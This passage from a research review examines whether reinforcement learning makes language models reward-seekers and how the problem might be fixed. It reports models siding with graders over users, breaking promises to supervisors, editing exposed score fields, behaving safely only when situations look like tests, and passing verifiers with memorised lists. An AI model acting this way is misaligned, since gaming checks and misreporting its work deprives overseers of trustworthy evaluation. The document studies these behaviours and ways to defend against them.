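where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority prefers the opposite. If the first copy used comprehensions in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 60 points. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, and its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched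 Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

The main experiment used checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gaps changed comparatively little over training. So the later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to authority in general.

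A second test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't complete the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same rate as in the first column. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest whichever side the grader took. The difference between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

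The study is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test whether variety causes the growth. The checkpoints come from one run and differ in how much training they had, and the researchers did not compare different numbers of environments. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to increase reward-seeking because following the grader scores well in many environments, but this repeats the selection argument. Testing the effect of variety would mean training copies of one model with the same compute on, say, 10 and 1,000 environments, then comparing their grader gaps.

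The growth may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, but did not succeed. This was a course project, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, its graders may have left less to exploit, or the model may have known too little about graders to use what it read. The code, documents and outputs are public, so others can check some of these explanations.

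### How far learned exploits travel

The selection argument also requires that reward-seeking learned in one environment spreads to others. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested a narrower version of this using four training games, each with a deliberate loophole. In the first, a model could limit safe behaviour to situations that looked like tests. In the second, it could copy text to raise an automatic score, in the third it could overstate its confidence in its answers, and in the fourth it could change an exposed score field.

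Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or even improved, so a designer who watched only that score could have missed the problem. The exploits transferred "in structured but limited ways". They also passed from a capable model to others that imitated it, and in several cases they persisted more when learned through reinforcement learning than through imitation.

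In the earlier example, limited transfer gives the general strategy between 10 and 1,000 effective updates. This transfer could occur because the model has learned to work out what the grader rewards, which should help it find new loopholes, or because it has several narrow tricks that happen to suit similar games. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader, as in the o3 experiment, could help distinguish these explanations.

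Models that learn to exploit a grader can also develop misbehaviour that is not an exploit. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes versions of Olmo-7b that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and also misbehaved in separate evaluations. The two Olmo results are compatible because they measure different things and this experiment studied models that had learned to cheat. Together they tentatively suggest that exploitable graders matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

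### Repairing and varying the grader

The most direct remedy is to repair the grader. If the ten flawed graders in the earlier example stop rewarding the wrong behaviour, reward-seeking loses its advantage over doing the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* offers some evidence that designers can predict the effect. Its equation forecast whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning and the constant from one run. But a grader could detect these misbehaviours, which made them easier to penalise than ones it would miss.

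Some flaws are hard to see because the grader accepts only correct answers. In the logic tasks of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a model should state a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The trained models instead listed each train's direction, which passed the check. A better grader could catch this by renaming the trains, or adding new ones, and applying the submitted answer again, because a real rule would still work but the list would fail.

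Even a perfectly repaired grader does not penalise reward-seeking. It only makes a reward-seeking agent behave well while the agent predicts that this grader, or a similar one, is scoring it.

Varying the grader applies domain randomisation to the reward. Suppose the toy shop has three graders, each with a different flaw. All of them accept the right jacket, but only one accepts the junk listing. If the shop picks a grader at random and the agent can't tell which, the junk earns 1/3 on average and the right jacket earns 1, so even a reward-seeker does best by buying the jacket. If the agent can identify the grader, it can buy the junk whenever the grader will accept it and still earn full reward every time. Varying the graders also doesn't help if all three have the same flaw.

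Hiding the grader may be harder than it sounds. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo, observes that models in many environments search for and reason about a literal grader, and also reason more generally about which graders are likely. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) adds that models adjust their behaviour to whichever authority they believe is judging them. If graders vary visibly, a model could therefore learn to treat each one differently.

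Puria suggests that removing knowledge about graders from a model's training data could also backfire. Models seem to follow automatic graders to the letter but read human intentions somewhat better. If a model became worse at telling the two apart, it might start treating people as it treats automatic graders. Puria considers this scenario possible but not the most likely.

### Levels where approval and intent differ

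Distinguishing levels are the remedy for other proxy goals, but they can work against reward-seeking only where the agent misjudges the grader. A reward-seeker that judges the grader correctly has no regret in any level, so choosing levels by regret would not expose it.

One of the o3 examples shows what such a level could look like. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The late checkpoint answered 4. A designer could train on similar tasks and reward odd answers, so that the model gets less reward when it trusts the stray block.

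But a model could do equally well in that training by learning to do what the user asks, or by learning to distrust stray descriptions of graders and make better guesses about the real grader. Højmark and colleagues give an example of the second kind of reasoning, in which a model decides to side with users because it expects graders to reward that.

As with any distinguishing level, the real grader also has to score these cases correctly, and they are the ones a cheap grader is most likely to get wrong. More expensive checks, such as careful human review, might be reliable enough. Redwood Research notes that good checks kept out of training can reveal whether a model has been exploiting the rest, which is a reason not to train on all of them.

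Training against visible reward-seeking may also fail to remove it. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside a sealed system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should take it. Penalising models that accept might only teach them to disbelieve such offers, or favour models that give up reward now to remain in use.

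### Changing what training reinforces

Inoculation prompting instead changes the instructions during training. In the toy shop, the prompt might say, "The scoring here is faulty; buy whatever scores highest." An agent that buys the junk is then following instructions. The hope is that training reinforces obedience rather than reward-seeking, and that the agent buys proper jackets again once that sentence is removed from the prompt.

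Puria describes the method as giving a rewarded action a different motive, so that training does not reinforce the harmful one. But training might still reinforce reward-seeking and tie it to other features of the environments that carry the instruction. This would be hard to detect, because the agent would behave well in ordinary tests and seek reward wherever it recognised something like its training. According to Højmark and colleagues' review of earlier work, inoculation prompting can partly reduce the harm but can still produce unwanted generalisation.

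A designer can also make the reward for a good outcome depend on whether good reasoning led to it, as a comment on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests. For example, a purchase would earn full reward only if the agent had reasoned about what the customer needs. But this requires a second grader to judge the reasoning, and a reward-seeker can try to satisfy that grader too. A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

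The remaining option is to make the intended strategy more common before reinforcement learning starts. In the example with ten flawed graders, about one update in ten moves the log-odds by 0.01 towards reward-seeking. Doubling the initial odds of the intended strategy over reward-seeking offsets $\ln 2 / 0.01 \approx 69$ of those updates, which occur over about 690 updates in total. A tenfold increase in the odds offsets the drift over about 2,300 updates. That could be enough for a short run, but a long one would still need better graders.
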